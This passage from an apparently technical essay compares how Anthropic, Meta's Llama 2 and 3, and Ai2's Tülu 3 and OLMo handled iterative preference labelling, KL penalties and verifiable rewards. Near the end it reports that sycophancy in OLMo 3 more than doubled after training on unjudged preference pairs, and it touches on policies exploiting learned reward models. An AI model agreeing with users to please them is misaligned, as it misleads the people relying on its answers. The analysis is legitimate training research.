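| Labeller | Crowdworkers | Human annotators | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
| Reward model | Retrained on old and new labels | Retrained as labels arrived | Retrained on all labels in every round | None for DPO |
| Paired responses | From one or two recent models | From two variants of the model | From two recent models | Mostly from other developers' models |
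| KL reference | Initial policy | "Original policy" | Probably each round's fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned starting model |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.001 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 0.1 | 5, divided by response length |
| Controlled test of rounds | One, with training sets of equal size | No | No | No |

### A test with human labels

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose the better of two responses at every turn. The team first collected 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness on a 52-billion-parameter model without preference training. It collected another 52,000 on responses that a reward model had ranked best out of several, usually 16. Then, over about five weeks, it retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly and collected 22,000 comparisons of the latest models' responses.

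Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models also trained on the weekly labels. But those models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the original 44,000 comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage of collection. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

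People supplied the labels and judged the results, so this test avoids the main weakness of the simulated ones. The two training sets were the same size, but the mixed one took more labels to produce. The models that wrote its later responses had learned from earlier labels, and by the end the team had collected 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness. A developer who could collect only 44,000 could not have produced that mixture. In the simulated experiment by Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, the hybrid learner stayed within its budget.

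The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. For a third of the mixture, a reward model picked the best of several responses from the original model, which required no new policy. Bai and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers probably got better at the task over time, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

The later comparisons were harder. The final reward model's predictions matched 74% of the original labels, 70% of the labels on the best-of-16 responses and 67% of the weekly labels. If closer pairs alone caused this drop, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a weekly label carried about 15% more information about the reward gap than an original label. This difference is small, so the later labels were probably more useful because they compared good responses that the original model rarely produced.

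### Keeping the reward model up to date

Llama 2's developers collected new labels on the latest models before each round of training because, in their experience, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses from a newer policy. To check for over-optimisation, they also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on open-source data. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the team suggests that the regular updates may have helped, though confirming this would require a run with an old reward model.

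The new model and the previous one both generated responses for the next round of labelling. This made the pairs more varied and showed whether the new model was better, without a separate set of validation labels.

RLHF-V3, which learned only from the best responses of RLHF-V2, was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data solved the problem. The theorems do not rule out such a decline, because their guarantees hold only on average over prompts.

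Llama 3's developers trained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far, but for DPO they used mainly the latest batches, whose responses were closest to those of the current policy. This makes sense if a reward model can use a wide range of comparisons but a policy learns most from responses like its own.

Annotators could also edit the better response in a pair, and the team ranked the edited version above both originals. An editor can write a good response that the model would almost never produce, so the lower bounds for learners that only sample from a model do not apply.

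Meta discarded pairs in which annotators only slightly preferred one response. This probably removes noise, but it also exaggerates the reward gap. Suppose labellers perceive the true gap plus logistic noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the developer keeps only pairs with a perceived gap larger than 1 in either direction. If the true gap is 1, the better response wins 73% of all comparisons but 81% of those kept. DPO would then learn a gap of 1.43, which for this pair has the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.07.

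### Why the KL coefficients are hard to compare

In Anthropic's runs, the KL divergence from the initial policy was typically below 100, so at β = 0.001 the penalty was typically less than 0.1. A reward advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Xiong and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for optimising a KL-regularised reward, but its penalty was too weak to influence the policy much.

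The policy probably stayed as close as it did because training ended early. For much of each run, the reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. Exact Gibbs policies follow the same relation if rewards under π0 are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of s, the Gibbs policy has

KL = s²/(2β²) and an average reward higher by s²/β, which equals s√(2KL).

For s = 1, a divergence of 100 corresponds to a β of about 0.07, while a β of 0.001 would allow a divergence of 500,000. Real rewards do not follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, but the difference is so large that we can infer almost nothing from the reported β about where training ended.

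Llama 2's developers set β to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, after rescaling the rewards to a standard spread. The same calculation gives divergences of 5,000 and 20,000. They ran PPO for only 200 to 400 steps and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so early stopping probably mattered more than the KL penalty here too.

Llama 3 was trained using DPO with a β of 0.1, a common value, but the reference model seems to have changed between rounds. In each round, the team started again from the pretrained model, fine-tuned it partly on the best of 10 to 30 responses from a recent model, and then ran DPO. If DPO used that fine-tuned model as its reference, as is usual, the reference already contained improvements from earlier rounds, and theorems that assume a fixed π0 do not apply. The team also added a loss term that keeps preferred responses likely and averaged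 the weights of models from different runs, so the final model is not the Gibbs policy of any single round.

For Tülu 3, Ai2 divided each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, |y|. If a policy fits the labels exactly under this version of DPO, then

π(y) = π0(y) exp(|y| (r(y) − b)/β),

where the constant b makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 5, a response with a reward 0.1 above b becomes 2.7 times as likely if it has 50 tokens, but about 22,000 times as likely if it has 500. This is not the Gibbs policy, so the guarantees for J do not cover it.

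Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO because it did best on benchmarks. In a test on UltraFeedback, it raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO lowered the score to 55.2. But the team tried six settings of the length-normalised version and only one of ordinary DPO, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

### When labels cost almost nothing

The Tülu 3 team labeled its data by having GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt, then pairing the best with one of the others. Most of the responses came from other developers' models. In a test with the same set of prompts, adding pairs with one response from Tülu's own fine-tuned model improved the average score. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for offline training.

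Another test by Ai2 shows that the number of labelled pairs can be a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains. UltraFeedback has four rated responses for each of about 64,000 prompts. Pairing the responses in more ways increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 but hardly changed the average score, while adding new prompts helped. The ratings already determine the winner of every pair, so the extra pairs contain no new judgements.

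Ai2 labeled nearly half of the preference pairs for its later OLMo 3 without having anyone or any model judge the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response in 125,000 pairs and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The only basis for these labels is the assumption that the larger model's response is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and a further 10,000 pairs covered conversations with several turns.

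Training on unjudged pairs saves more labels than iteration could, but it can have side effects. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the next stage of training. A version trained only on judged pairs had a lower rate than one trained only on unjudged pairs. A labeller comparing OLMo's own responses might have noticed the change, but neither response in the unjudged pairs came from OLMo.

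### Rewards that a program can check

In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, a program scores the policy's answers in place of a reward model. The policy answers about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and receives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ai2 calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhao and colleagues class RLVR as on-policy learning in their survey of post-training.

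Each check is a new observation of the true reward, at least for correctness, unlike a score from an old reward model. Meta found such checks useful when it generated code to fine-tune Llama 3. Training the largest model on its own code did not help and could make the model worse, so the team ran the programs and used the results to correct them.

Ai2 kept the KL penalty for RLVR, but with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, it has little effect on the optimal policy. The Gibbs formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10/β). For the final 8-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05, so this factor is about 10^87, and the optimal policy is practically the same as π0 with the wrong answers removed. If π0 is right 1% of the time, the KL divergence of that policy from π0 is log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty is only 0.23. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Ai2 gives β as 0.07 in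 one place and 0.7 in another, but even at 0.7 the factor is about 1.6 million.

Some later recipes for reasoning models leave out the KL term. A program that checks answers is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less reason to stay close to π0. The developer may also want the model to reason in ways that π0 rarely does. Removing the penalty also saves memory, since computing it requires a copy of the reference model. Tülu 3's developers had to run that copy alongside the policy and a third model that estimated future rewards.

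The penalty is still useful. Without it, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, including one that always solves a problem the same way. Adding even a small penalty makes the optimum the policy that preserves π0's variety among correct answers.

The KL penalty also protects qualities that the program does not check. When Ai2 lowered β, the policy moved further from π0 and its average score over all benchmarks usually fell. Even with the penalty, RLVR lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 87.2% to 85.5% while raising its score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 kept the penalty for a later 32-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.1.

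Many of the earlier results no longer apply when β is zero. There is no unique Gibbs policy to aim for, and the bounds containing 1/β or exp(2/β) become infinite. The two-stage guarantee by Song and colleagues also fails, because it relies on the penalty to keep the policy near π0. The factor 1/c² disappears when correctness checks replace comparisons, whether or not the developer keeps the KL term.

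The model still has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 85% of cases, and it then learns nothing from the rewards. Generating responses here takes far more compute than labelling them, so Foster and colleagues' lower bound on samples is more relevant than any bound on labels.

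A developer can also make correct answers more common by improving the model before reinforcement learning begins. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reports that adding instructions and reasoning examples to the training data before fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, with the total amount of data held constant.

### What the reports cannot show

Developers usually change more between rounds than the responses that people label. Later versions of Llama 2 had more labels and better reward models than earlier ones, and the last version was also trained with PPO. Llama 3's developers gave annotators more complex prompts as the model improved. The gains from one round to the next therefore do not measure the benefit of sampling from a newer policy by itself.

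The size of the gains also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version of Llama 2 won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT. In a human evaluation on different prompts, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie, a win rate of about 52% if a tie counts as half a win.

Developers of closed models publish much less about their training. Anthropic's report is from 2022, so it is not a reliable guide to how the company trains its current models. Meta used rejection sampling in both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Lambert notes that even for this method, the literature does not document well how developers choose prompts and reward models or how they order the steps.

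Developers work in rounds, but this does not show that rounds save labels. Llama 2's reward models were still improving as the team added data, so more labels were useful, but we do not know how many a one-shot pipeline would have needed. Developers also use rounds for other reasons, such as to find the model's weak points and choose new prompts that address them. To measure the saving, a developer would have to collect the same number of labels on responses from the starting model and train on them with the final recipe.
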